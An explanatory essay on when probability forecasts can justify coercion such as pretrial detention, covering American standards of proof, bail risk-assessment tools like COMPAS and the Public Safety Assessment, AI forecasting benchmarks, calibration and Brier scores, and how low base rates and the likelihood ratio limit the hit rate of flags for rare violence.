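# When a machine's probability forecast can justify coercion

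## What it means to coerce someone on a forecast

An American judge must decide whether to release a defendant or jail them until trial. A risk-assessment tool, a formula that turns recorded facts such as past arrests and missed court dates into a score, has labelled the defendant high risk for violence. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) projects that, with current tools, about 11 of every 100 defendants given this label would be arrested for a violent felony before trial if released. The judge must rule without knowing whether this defendant would be one of the 11.

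American courts run assessments of this sort on more than a million defendants a year. Much of the push came from reformers who wanted to replace money bail, which keeps people in jail because they cannot pay, with decisions based on risk. Mayson pointed out in *Dangerous Defendants* (2018) that the reform barely addressed the basic question of what probability of future crime justifies jail, or even a lesser restraint such as a GPS monitor. The same question arises whenever someone has the power to use force based on a probability. An AI company may estimate the probability that a user is planning an attack, and a government may do the same for an imminent strike by a neighbouring state or a catastrophe caused by the next generation of AI models.

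### Forecasts, base rates and coercive acts

A forecast is a probability given to an event that has not yet happened. The judge's 11% is a conditional forecast, the chance of an arrest if the defendant goes free. Police sometimes arrest innocent people and often fail to arrest guilty ones, so the number is only an indirect measure of the violence that worries the judge. If the defendant stays in jail, the forecast can't be checked, because nobody learns whether the crime would have happened.

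Any such forecast depends on a base rate, meaning how common the event is in the group considered. Pollanen puts the rate of violent re-arrest before trial at 2–5% in most American jurisdictions, and the 11% figure is based on a rate of 3%. Someone given the label is therefore between three and four times as likely to face a violent re-arrest as the average released defendant, but still unlikely to face one. A judge who hears only one of these facts may well decide differently from a judge who hears only the other. The base rate also depends on the event being forecast, and for re-arrest on any charge it is 20–30%.

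To coerce people is to make them do or suffer something by force or threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* sets aside looser senses, such as social disapproval or emotional manipulation, and traces the narrower one through several centuries of writing about the state. J. R. Lucas, a British philosopher it quotes, took imprisonment as the paradigm because a prison frustrates even someone who never gives in. Threats count too. In a simplified version of Robert Nozick's 1969 analysis, one party coerces another by credibly announcing a consequence that makes an action less attractive, so that the other drops the action at least partly for that reason. Philosophers typically treat coercion as wrong unless something justifies it, and few think it can never be justified. Anyone who coerces on a forecast offers the forecast as part of the justification.

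Coercive acts differ enormously in what they take away. A rough ranking, from mild to severe, runs as follows.

| Act | What the target loses | A forecast that might prompt it |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Privacy, for minutes or hours | This person is about to commit a crime |
| Monitoring | Privacy of movement or communication, for weeks or longer | This defendant may offend while awaiting trial |
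| Licence refusal | The chance to carry on some activity or business | This applicant's work will endanger the public |
| Detention | Freedom of movement, and often a job or a home | This defendant will turn violent if released |
| Punishment | Liberty, with public blame added, sometimes life | This convict will kill again |
| Armed force | Life, including the lives of bystanders | This state is preparing to attack |

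The order is not strict, since a permanent ban from a profession can harm someone more than a night in a cell. Refusing a licence also differs from the other acts because it involves no physical force. The applicant is coerced by what would happen if they went ahead without one, such as a fine or the seizure of equipment, so the refusal fits Nozick's analysis of threats.

### Between the number and the act

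A threshold is the probability at which an authority may take a given action. The designer of a risk-assessment tool has to pick one, because the tool must start calling people "high risk" at some score. A judge cannot tell from that label alone what probability it represents. Mayson collected the figures for three American tools. In the federal instrument, defendants in the top bracket had a 10% chance of re-arrest for any crime before trial. In Florida's, the high-risk group had a 16% chance over six months. In the Public Safety Assessment, the tool that state courts used most, defendants flagged as high risk for violence had about an 8% chance of re-arrest on a violent charge within six months.

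Five questions lie between a number like these and an act.

- Is the number accurate? The judge needs to know whether about 11 in 100 of the defendants who score 11% really do go on to face arrest for violence. The answer depends partly on the records behind the score, which may reflect how closely police watch a neighbourhood as much as what its residents do.
- Is it the right kind of evidence? The score comes from what other people with similar records did. When federal prosecutors asked a court to hold Anthony Salerno, whom they described as the boss of the Genovese crime family, they relied on wiretapped conversations and on witnesses who would tie him to two murder conspiracies. That evidence concerned Salerno himself.
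- Is it high enough? An 11% chance of violence might justify regular check-ins with a court officer and fall well short of justifying six months in jail. The answer depends on the harm feared and on how much the act takes from the person.
- Is it too early to act? The period before trial often lasts from six months to two years, and the forecast covers all of it. A judge can often release a defendant on conditions and revisit the decision if something changes. A police officer facing someone who has just drawn a gun cannot wait.
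- Who answers for it? If the decision is wrong, somebody should have to give reasons for it, and the person on the receiving end should have a way to contest them.

The Bail Reform Act of 1984, the federal law that governed Salerno's detention, gives defendants the right to have a lawyer, testify and cross-examine the government's witnesses, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Salerno* (1987) describes it. A judge who orders detention must put the findings and reasons in writing, and the defendant can appeal immediately. A probability alone does not settle the decision, because the judge must find that no condition of release, or combination of conditions, would reasonably assure the safety of other people. A defendant could score well above 11% and still go home if a curfew and a monitor would be enough to protect others.

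### Standards of proof

Long before risk-assessment tools existed, the law used standards of proof to set how sure an authority must be. The burden of proof determines which side must establish a fact, and the standard of proof determines how strongly that side must establish it. Gardiner's *Legal Burdens of Proof and Statistical Evidence* sets out the five main standards of American law, listed here from weakest to strongest.

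- Reasonable suspicion allows police to stop someone briefly and search them.
- Probable cause allows arrests, indictments and more substantial searches.
- Preponderance of the evidence, the usual civil standard, asks whether a claim is more likely true than not.
- Clear and convincing evidence asks for noticeably more than that, and applies for example to libel, child custody and commitment to a mental institution.
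- Proof beyond reasonable doubt is the standard for a criminal conviction.

Scholars and judges have attached rough percentages to all five standards, from as little as 10% for reasonable suspicion to 90–95% for proof beyond a reasonable doubt, though courts seldom treat the standards as numbers.

Courts use different standards of proof to divide the risk of error between the two sides. The U.S. Supreme Court explained this in *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a case about a man whose mother had petitioned to have him committed indefinitely to a state mental hospital. The Court reasoned that society has little stake in who wins an ordinary lawsuit over money, so the two sides share the risk about equally and a preponderance of the evidence is enough. In a criminal trial, society takes on nearly all the risk by requiring proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and accepts that some guilty people will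 go free. For commitment to a hospital, the Court chose a standard in between, clear and convincing evidence. It found a preponderance too weak because the patient stood to lose more from a mistake than the state did, but it doubted that psychiatrists could ever prove future danger beyond a reasonable doubt.

American law applies much the same scale to preventive measures, according to Slobogin (2011) in *Prevention as the Primary Goal of Sentencing*. A brief stop on the street requires reasonable suspicion, and emergency commitment to a hospital requires probable cause. Detention before trial requires a preponderance of the evidence or clear and convincing evidence, and long-term commitment requires clear and convincing evidence. The state usually needs proof beyond a reasonable doubt to confine someone as a sexually violent predator after a prison sentence, or to impose a death sentence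 because of future danger. Slobogin calls this principle risk-proportionality, meaning that the more an intervention takes from a person, the stronger the showing of risk it requires.

Even when the standard of proof is high, the threshold can be low, because the thing to be proved may itself be a probability. Slobogin's example is the Texas death penalty statute, which requires the prosecution to show beyond reasonable doubt "a probability" that the offender would commit further acts of violence that threaten society. A jury could be certain that such a probability exists and still think it is less than one half. On Slobogin's reading, even the likelihood of a simple assault might satisfy the statute. Under the same wording, a court could find it proved beyond doubt that the defendant in the opening case has an 11% chance of committing violence, and inquire no further.

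### Named people and general rules

So far, the person coerced has been the person the forecast is about. Governments also coerce by general rule. A speed limit rests on a forecast that fast driving will kill people, and it binds every driver, including careful ones who would never have hit anyone. A law requiring all developers of large AI models to pass safety tests before release would work in the same way. It would rest on a forecast about the activity, not an accusation that any particular developer is about to cause a disaster. The law's supporters would have to show that the activity is risky enough to justify burdening everyone who takes part.

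The two forms call for different procedures. A defendant facing detention gets a hearing. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), a Colorado tax case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the state need not hear each person before adopting a rule that binds more than a few people. People bound by such a rule mostly have to protect themselves through politics.

Applying a general rule can still mean coercing a named person on a forecast. When a regulator refuses one company a licence because it expects that company to cause harm, the company is in roughly the defendant's position. By contrast, a court that fines a driver for speeding needs no forecast, because it only has to decide whether the driver broke the limit. A legislature can thus make its prediction once, when it writes the rule, and leave the courts to deal with breaches that have already happened.

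Rules can also single out people for what they are. In his dissent in *Salerno*, Justice Thurgood Marshall imagined Congress finding that unemployed people commit much of the country's violent crime, much of it at night, and then allowing judges to impose a dusk-to-dawn curfew on anyone without a job. Marshall thought this result absurd and argued that the majority's reasoning would permit it. A driver can slow down, but an unemployed person may have no way to leave the group under curfew.

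### Punishment and prevention

Marshall was attacking the distinction between punishment and regulation on which the *Salerno* majority based its decision. Punishment responds to a past wrong, while prevention aims to avert a future harm and may fall on someone who has done nothing wrong. Stevenson and Mayson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* (2022), note that liberal democracies ordinarily use preventive detention, including immigration detention, civil commitment and the quarantine of people with infectious diseases. The state doesn't claim that people detained in these ways deserve to lose their liberty.

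The U.S. Supreme Court also classed detention before trial as regulation rather than punishment. It looked first at what Congress had intended, and then at whether the detention served a purpose other than punishment and was not excessive for that purpose. Congress had wanted to stop people on release from committing crimes, the Act covered only serious charges, and other law limited how long detention could last. The Supreme Court reversed the Court of Appeals, which had reasoned that criminal law holds people accountable for what they have done, not for what others expect them to do.

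The two aims also require different kinds of fact. According to *Addington*, the basic issue in a criminal trial is whether the accused committed the act alleged. A court deciding whether someone is dangerous may accept every factual claim in the file and still be unsure, because it must predict the future from those facts. Addington himself conceded that he was mentally ill and did not dispute the state's factual evidence. He argued only that the evidence gave no substantial basis for calling him dangerous.

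Some decisions respond to a past act and also try to prevent a future one. A Texas jury weighing a death sentence has already convicted the defendant of a killing, and must then predict what that person will do next. Pretrial detention combines the two less obviously, since the state may hold only people it has charged with a crime, yet it holds them for what they might do next. Mayson tests how much the charge matters by imagining a state that runs criminal records through a risk-assessment tool at its motor vehicle offices and detains any visitor with at least a 16% chance of arrest in the next six months. She expects most people would object, though the visitors are exactly as dangerous as defendants with the same score. She finds no clear constitutional, moral or practical reason to treat the two groups differently when general dangerousness is the only ground for restraint. The majority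 in *Salerno* had relied on the difference, stressing that the Act reached only people under arrest for extremely serious offences, and that the government first had to show probable cause to believe they had committed them.

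## How machine forecasts are made and how far they can be trusted

Machine forecasts come from two very different kinds of system. The risk-assessment tools in American bail courts work much like scored questionnaires. AI forecasters are language-model systems that take a question in plain language, search for information, reason about it and return a probability.

### Adding up points

The Public Safety Assessment is a typical points tool. Its designers searched the records of released defendants for facts associated with a new arrest, then assigned whole-number points to those with the strongest association. For the violence flag, a defendant gets two points if the current charge is violent, and a third if the defendant is also 20 or younger. Another pending charge adds one point, an earlier conviction adds one, and earlier violent convictions add one or two. A defendant with four or more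 points is flagged. A 19-year-old with no earlier convictions who is accused of robbery while another charge is pending has four points and is flagged, while a 35-year-old in the same position has three and is not.

Points become a probability only when someone counts what happened to past defendants with the same result. Mayson's figure of about 8% for the violence flag comes from such a count.

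Anyone can check the sum by hand, and the same answers always produce the same score. But facts that aren't on the form don't affect the score, so a defendant who started a steady job last month can get the same score as one who threatened a neighbour last night. The records also cover only people whom judges released, so if judges nearly always jail a certain type of defendant, the designers have few past cases of that type to learn from.

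### Searching, reasoning and averaging

An AI forecaster can take the job and the threat into account if it finds information about them. Most AI forecasters are built from a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude. The blogger Scott Alexander explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) that developers add a "scaffold", a program that uses prompts and tools to lead the model through a long research process.

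The simplest forecasting bots run on short instructions. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs dozens of its own bots in its tournaments, and *FutureEval Spring Results* prints their instructions. Each bot searches the internet and then answers a prompt of about 30 lines. The prompt includes questions about how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how each outcome might come about. It also includes a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. The bot does this five times and submits a combined probability.

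Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a more elaborate system from the investment firm Bridgewater, which works in three steps.

1. Several agents research the question independently. Each one chooses its next search in the light of what it has already found, then gives a probability and its reasoning.
2. A supervisor agent reads the reasoning, looks for disagreements and runs further searches to settle them, often to check a base rate.
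3. A formula pushes the resulting probability away from 50%.

The developers added the first two steps because single runs were unstable. One agent would miss an important article, and another would use the wrong base rate. A plain average of many runs worked well. When the developers instead asked a model to weigh all the forecasts, accuracy fell because the model gave outlying forecasts too much weight. The formula in the third step corrects the model's tendency to hedge toward 50%, which is probably a side effect of training on human feedback. Without the correction, an event with a true probability of 85% might get a forecast of 60%.

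The accuracy of a model's forecasts depends heavily on what its search finds. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested a small forecasting model on questions with a specific answer. The model was right 86–94% of the time when the news articles it received mentioned that answer, and 26–33% of the time when they didn't. But in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025), added news improved forecasts in some subjects and worsened them in others, where models gave too much weight to rumours and recent events or lost track of how the question defined its terms.

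A model can also answer the same question differently when asked again. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) ran a small open model twice on identical questions. The probability changed by 0.06 on average between runs, and the answer flipped in 12% of cases, even though each run took the median of five attempts. Larger systems that average more runs should be steadier.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

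A forecaster can be good in two separate ways. It is calibrated if events it gives a probability of 20% happen about 20% of the time. It discriminates well if it gives higher probabilities to cases where the event happens than to cases where it doesn't.

Imagine that police re-arrest 25 out of 100 released defendants. Tool A gives everyone a 25% chance of re-arrest. Tool B gives 40 people a 40% chance and the other 60 a 15% chance. Police re-arrest 16 of the 40 and 9 of the 60. Tool C uses the same two groups but doubles Tool B's probabilities.

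| Tool | Probabilities given | Calibrated? | Separates people? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% for everyone | Yes | No | 0.1875 |
| B | 40% for 40 people, 15% for 60 | Yes | Somewhat | 0.1725 |
| C | 80% for 40 people, 30% for 60 | No | As well as B | 0.25 |

Tool A is perfectly calibrated but does not help a judge tell which defendants are riskier. Tool C ranks people as well as Tool B does, but a judge who took its numbers literally would think the riskier group is twice as dangerous as it is.

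Researchers often measure discrimination by comparing pairs of people, one whom police re-arrested and one whom they did not, and calculating how often the tool gives the re-arrested person the higher score. Ties count as half. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. Tools B and C both get 0.66.

The Brier score rewards calibration and discrimination together. It is the average squared gap between each probability and what happened:

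Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, the same as Tool C. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30% gets the best expected score by answering 30%, so there is no advantage in exaggerating.

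Bad calibration is the easier fault to fix. Anyone who knows Tool C's record can halve its forecasts to get Tool B's, and the last step of the Bridgewater system makes a similar correction. Adjusting Tool A's forecasts this way would not help, because they contain no information about who is riskier.

### Where AI forecasters stood at the end of 2026

ForecastBench is the main public test comparing AI forecasters with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

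*A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) introduced the test and found that the best models did about as well as the median forecast in a survey of the public and clearly worse than superforecasters. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found superforecasters still ahead by a modest margin.

AI models had probably caught up with superforecasters by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute found no statistically significant difference between the superforecasters and the top system, from Cassi AI (p = 0.41). If the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 41% of the time. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were about 0.15. High p-values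 don't prove equality, and the institute claimed only that its data fit parity better than an AI lead. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the median superforecaster on market questions. The institute considers these a better test of human-like skill because they often require judgment about one-off events.

ForecastBench publishes its results as an index equal to 100 × (1 − the square root of the Brier score). Always answering 50% earns 50, and perfect foresight earns 100. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the overall scores as 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people. The best AI systems therefore roughly match superforecasters, but both are far from perfect. A forecaster would score 68.9, for example, by giving a 68.9% chance to every event that happened and a 31.1% chance to every event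 that didn't.

The figure for human forecasters is also old. The superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, and the AI systems have since answered different questions. The institute adjusts for differences in difficulty but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, criticized the comparison on several grounds in its reply, *Not So Fast*. The humans worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although trials have shown that teams beat individuals. Some "market" questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, can be answered with only a sports database. The company also pointed to copying, since forecasters on ForecastBench can see the market's price for each market question, and one model's answers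 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw.

To study copying, *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 423,396 forecasts with market prices. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, which was needed because a few of 527 entries will look good by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. The test is harsh because the benchmark scores entries against the price on the day forecasts were due, while the price forecasters saw was ten days older. But 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better than a copy of that older price.

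Dominus also compared ForecastBench's own basic models with and without the market price. They scored 51.5 without it, close to the score for always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. These models lacked the search tools of a full AI forecaster, which would probably do better without the price. But no market quotes a price on whether a particular defendant will turn violent, so a court could not give its forecaster one.

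AI forecasts seem to contain information that market prices lack. On a harder set of 1,610 market questions, Alur and colleagues found that their system was slightly less accurate than the market, but combining the two forecasts was more accurate than using the market's alone.

Metaculus has the better evidence on parity, because its professionals and bots answer the same questions at about the same time, and the professionals can discuss them. On a yes-or-no question, it scores one side against the other as 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the actual outcome. On 1 December 2026, Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals had beaten a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question. That is about the difference between giving the actual outcome a probability of 50.13% and giving it 50%. The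 p-value was 0.935, so the result is no real evidence that the professionals were better. In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20 points, which is roughly the difference between 61% and 50%. In summer 2026, individual professionals kept a larger lead than the team did, and four of the ten beat every bot.

Live tournaments also avoid the main problem with testing forecasters on past events, which is that a model may already know the answer from its training or find it in a later article. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns of a second problem, that questions written from news stories tend to be about things that happened, so a forecaster can score well by guessing "yes" to oddly specific ones.

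### What the scores leave out

Most of these questions are about what will happen, but someone deciding whether to use force needs to know what will happen if they act and what will happen if they don't. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the ForecastBench team tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year earlier, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. In November 2026 the experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

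An accurate conditional forecast can mislead people about the effect of an action. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, an essay on using prediction markets to choose policies, explains that if A has a 90% chance given B, then someone who observes B should expect A. It doesn't follow that bringing about B would make A likely. Suppose police re-arrest 30% of defendants who wear a GPS monitor and 20% of those who don't. The monitors may still prevent crime, because judges assign them to the defendants they worry about most. A forecaster might also correctly give a high chance of war if an army mobilises, because armies mobilise when war is already close. A general would be wrong to read that number as the effect of mobilising.

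A causal forecast has to hold other circumstances fixed. Alexander describes doing this by asking an AI forecaster about every combination of the relevant facts. Ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but manageable for a machine. At least one company tries something similar, though no study has measured how well it works. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are testing causal forecasts in the strategy game *Freeciv*, where they can reload a saved game, change a single decision and see what difference it makes.

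Long-range forecasts are hard to check because the tournaments favour questions that resolve within months. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about long-term risks such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on the 38 near-term questions that could be scored by mid-2025. Their forecasts for later decades remain untested. When Alexander tried two AI forecasters on the same long-range question, they gave 7% and 8.8%, and nobody will be able to tell which was better until 2040. Forecasts of AI progress have a poor record even over short periods, with top human and AI forecasters both guessing too low.

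Errors in forecasting very rare events barely affect the scores. Suppose an attack happens in one of every 1,000 cases, and one forecaster always gives it a probability of 0.1% while another gives it 1%. Their Brier scores will differ by about 0.00008 on average, too little to show on a leaderboard, but an authority that trusted the second forecaster would expect ten times as many attacks as actually occur. Telling the two apart with any confidence could take thousands of similar cases, more than exist for surprise attacks by neighbouring states.

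### Reference classes and rival models

Any probability for a single case is based on a set of other cases, called a reference class, which somebody has to choose. The 19-year-old accused of robbery belongs to the classes of released defendants, teenagers, people accused of robbery and people who live with their parents. Police re-arrest a different share of each class, so the probability depends on which class is chosen. The logician John Venn described this difficulty in the 1860s, and philosophers now call it the reference class problem.

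Using the narrowest class that fits gives unreliable rates, because narrow classes contain few past cases and the narrowest contains only the defendant. The designers of a points tool choose the class once, when they decide which questions go on the form, but an AI forecaster may choose a different class on every run. For a possible attack by a neighbouring state, the class might be all border disputes, disputes in which troops have gathered, or the history of the two countries, and the rates could differ widely.

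Two equally accurate tools can give the same person different scores, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. In a hypothetical example with 400 past defendants in four equal groups, one tool uses only age and the other uses only whether a second charge is pending.

| Group of 100 | Re-arrests | Age tool | Pending-charge tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, charge pending | 40 | 30% | 30% |
| Young, no charge pending | 20 | 30% | 15% |
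| Older, charge pending | 20 | 15% | 30% |
| Older, no charge pending | 10 | 15% | 15% |

Both tools are calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.169, but they give different forecasts for half the defendants. If the court detains anyone above 25%, it would jail a young defendant with no pending charge if it used the age tool, but not if it used the other. A better tool would use both facts and give that defendant 20%. But the same problem arises with other facts, because designers with dozens of possible facts and limited records can build many formulas that perform almost equally well.

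A defendant detained because of one tool's score has a reasonable complaint if an equally accurate tool would have led to their release. A court could respond by scoring each defendant with several such tools and detaining only when they agree, or by showing the judge the full range of scores. A court using an AI forecaster would also need to run it more than once, because the same system can give different answers to the same question.

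### What a probability for one person describes

The two tools give the young defendant 30% and 15%. Both are well calibrated, so calibration can't show which figure is right. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, and no single outcome can show that a forecast of 30% was right or wrong.

If a probability is just a frequency, then the 30% describes young defendants as a class, and it applies to this defendant only because somebody put them in that class. Some philosophers think a person may have a real tendency to do something, as a loaded die tends to land on six. We can measure the die's tendency by throwing it a thousand times, but the defendant lives through the months before trial only once, so nobody could tell a 30% tendency from a 15% one by observation.

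On a third view, the number measures how strongly the available evidence supports a prediction. This view fits forecasters' practice best, since they change their numbers when they learn something new. It also explains how both tools can be right, because each uses different evidence. On this view, the 30% describes the defendant based on age alone.

Anyone can check how often the tool's 30% forecasts have come true, and among which people. An insurer setting prices for thousands of drivers needs little more than that. A judge using the age tool can truthfully tell the defendant that police re-arrested 60 of the 200 young people in the records. The defendant can reply that they have no other charge pending, and that police re-arrested 20 of the 100 young people in that position.

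## Why most people flagged for a rare harm would not have caused it

In the bail case, about 11% of the people the tool labels high-risk would go on to a violent arrest. This share, called the hit rate, depends on the base rate and on the likelihood ratio, which is how often the tool flags people who will go on to a violent arrest divided by how often it flags people who won't.

Suppose a court releases 10,000 defendants and police later arrest 300 of them (3%) for a violent felony. A tool had flagged 40% of those 300 and 10% of the other 9,700.

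| | Violent arrest | No violent arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 970 | 1,090 |
| Not flagged | 180 | 8,730 | 8,910 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Only 120 of the 1,090 flags are right. The tool flags a small share of harmless defendants, but there are 32 harmless defendants for every violent one, so wrong flags outnumber right ones by eight to one. A flag is still informative, since 11% of flagged defendants are later arrested for violence, compared with 2% of the rest. But most of the violent arrests, 180 of 300, involve people the tool did not flag. The tool's yes-or-no forecasts are right in 88.5% of cases, while a forecast that nobody will turn violent would be right in 97%.

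Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same hit rate without a table. It is simplest in odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The number of right flags is the share of violent defendants flagged times the base rate times the number of defendants. The number of wrong flags is the share of harmless defendants flagged times the rest of the population. Dividing one by the other gives:

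odds after the flag = likelihood ratio × odds before the flag

Here the likelihood ratio is 40% ÷ 10% = 4, and the odds before the flag are 3 to 97. The odds after the flag are therefore 12 to 97, a probability of 12/109, or 11%.

### The likelihood ratio wall

Pollanen turns the formula round to find how strong a tool must be to reach a chosen hit rate, h, when the base rate is b:

required likelihood ratio = h/(1 − h) × (1 − b)/b

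| Base rate | For a 25% hit rate | For a 50% hit rate | For a 75% hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 10% | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 5% | 6.3 | 19 | 57 |
| 3% | 10.8 | 32 | 97 |
| 1% | 33 | 99 | 297 |

At a 3% base rate, a flag is right half the time only if the tool is about 32 times as likely to flag a violent defendant as a harmless one. To reach that ratio in the example, a tool that still flagged 120 of the violent defendants would have to cut its wrong flags from 970 to 120. Pollanen estimates that this ratio, called the likelihood ratio, is about 2 to 6 for current tools. At this base rate, the same limit applies to a points-based tool, an AI forecaster and a judge relying on a hunch, because it depends only on how often each one flags violent and harmless defendants.

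A court can raise the likelihood ratio by flagging only the most extreme scores, but then it misses more of the people it wants to find. The Public Safety Assessment ranks a violent defendant above a non-violent one in about 65% of pairs. Pollanen argues that because the scores separate the two groups so weakly, a cut-off strict enough to be right about half the people it flags would flag very few people and miss most of the violence.

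Recalibration, such as halving the forecasts of a tool that doubles every risk, cannot help either, because it keeps people in the same order. If a court flags everyone who scores 80% or more, and recalibration turns 80% into 12%, then the people now at 12% or more are the same people as before, so the likelihood ratio and the hit rate stay the same. Pollanen proves this for any adjustment that preserves the order of the scores. Some methods also merge neighbouring scores, which removes possible cut-offs and adds no information.

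### What current tools have achieved

Much of the public evidence concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica matched the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 with their arrests over the next two years, counting medium and high scores as flags. Of the flags for any new crime, 61% were right, compared with 20% of the flags for violent crime (389 of 1,986). The two scores had nearly the same likelihood ratio, 1.94 and 1.89. The hit rates differ because police re-arrested 45% of the defendants in the data for some crime and only 11% for a violent one.

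COMPAS's maker, Northpointe, objected that counting medium scores as flags inflated the errors, as recorded in ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*. Using the "high risk" label for violence in the same county's data, Pollanen calculated a likelihood ratio of 4.3, which makes the tool look stronger. The label was right 47% of the time (margin of error 41% to 53%). But the base rate in that sample was 17.3%, far above the usual rate of violent felony arrest before trial, partly because the data are based on a broader definition of violence. At a 3% base rate, the same tool would be right 12% of the time.

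Even the Broward hit rates are probably too high. Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that ProPublica had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up unless police had re-arrested them. The mistake left 998 extra re-arrested people in the general file. Without them, the rate of re-arrest for any crime falls from 45.1% to 36.2%, and the hit rate falls from 61% to 52%. The file on violent crime has the same fault. The likelihood ratio for any crime hardly changes, because Barenstein found that the correction barely affects the error rates among people who were re-arrested or among those who were not.

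Two recent studies test the Public Safety Assessment on felony defendants in New Mexico. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024) covers 22,387 cases from the state's most populous county. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) covers 10,872 cases from two other judicial districts. The likelihood ratios for this tool in the table are calculated from the counts published in these studies.

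| Flag | Event | Base rate | Likelihood ratio | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, high (Pollanen) | Violent re-arrest | 17.3% | 4.3 | 47% |
| COMPAS, medium or high (ProPublica) | Violent re-arrest | 11% | 1.9 | 20% |
| Public Safety Assessment, two districts | New violence before trial | 6% | 2.4 | 13% |
| Public Safety Assessment, Bernalillo County | New violence before trial | 4.8% | 1.9 | 9% |

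Both New Mexico results lie near the bottom of Pollanen's range. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg still recommend that courts keep using the tool as one consideration among several, and that judges get more information about how uncertain its violence flag is.

A stronger tool can have the same hit rate if the harm is rarer. OxMIV, a calculator for violent crime by people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, flags 62% of those who become violent and 6% of those who don't, according to *Prediction of Violence, Suicide Behaviors and Suicide Ideation*. Its likelihood ratio is therefore about 10, well above that of COMPAS, but only 11% of the people it flags become violent. More than 99% of the people it calls low risk do not, though nearly any method would do well on that measure when violence is so rare.

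### How many people a court must detain

Pollanen adapts a measure that doctors use, the number of patients they must treat for one to benefit, into the number needed to detain, which is 1 divided by the hit rate. At a likelihood ratio of 4 and a base rate of 3%, a court would have to jail nine flagged defendants to prevent one violent offence. The number is six at a base rate of 5%, and 25 at a base rate of 1%. In the example of 10,000 defendants, jailing all 1,090 who were flagged would prevent at most 120 of the 300 violent arrests.

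The number of people detained to prevent one offence doesn't show how long each person spends in jail, so Stevenson and Mayson use a fixed period. In a validation study of COMPAS, the highest-risk group had a 2.5% chance of arrest for a violent offence within a month, so a court would have to hold forty such people for a month each to prevent one offence. Longer detention would prevent more offences per person held but harm each of them more.

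The number needed to detain also assumes that jail prevents the offence and causes no others. *The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, 2016) compared defendants whose cases went to different judges. Detention reduced crime before trial but had no detectable effect on future crime. It also made conviction more likely, mainly because more defendants pleaded guilty. If detention postpones some offences without preventing them, the true number is higher.

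### How unequal policing lowers the limit

People who live where police make many stops can have more pending charges and other markers that points-based tools count, without being more violent than people elsewhere. Pollanen calls the resulting limit on accuracy the surveillance ceiling.

The effect of heavier policing on false flags grows quickly as a tool combines more markers. Suppose each marker appears in the records of 15% of harmless people in a lightly policed area and 35% in a heavily policed one, a little over twice the rate. If the markers are independent, the chance that a harmless person has three particular ones is 0.3% in the first area and 4.3% in the second, about 13 times as high. A tool that flags people with many markers will therefore flag harmless people much more often in the second area.

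Pollanen's numerical example uses these two percentages and ten moderately correlated markers. Both areas have a 3% base rate, and people who will turn violent have the same markers in both. The tool flags 62.4% of violent defendants in each area.

| | Lightly policed | Heavily policed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless people flagged | 1.1% | 14.8% |
| Likelihood ratio | 56.7 | 4.2 |
| Hit rate | 64% | 11% |
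| Number needed to detain | 1.6 | 9.1 |

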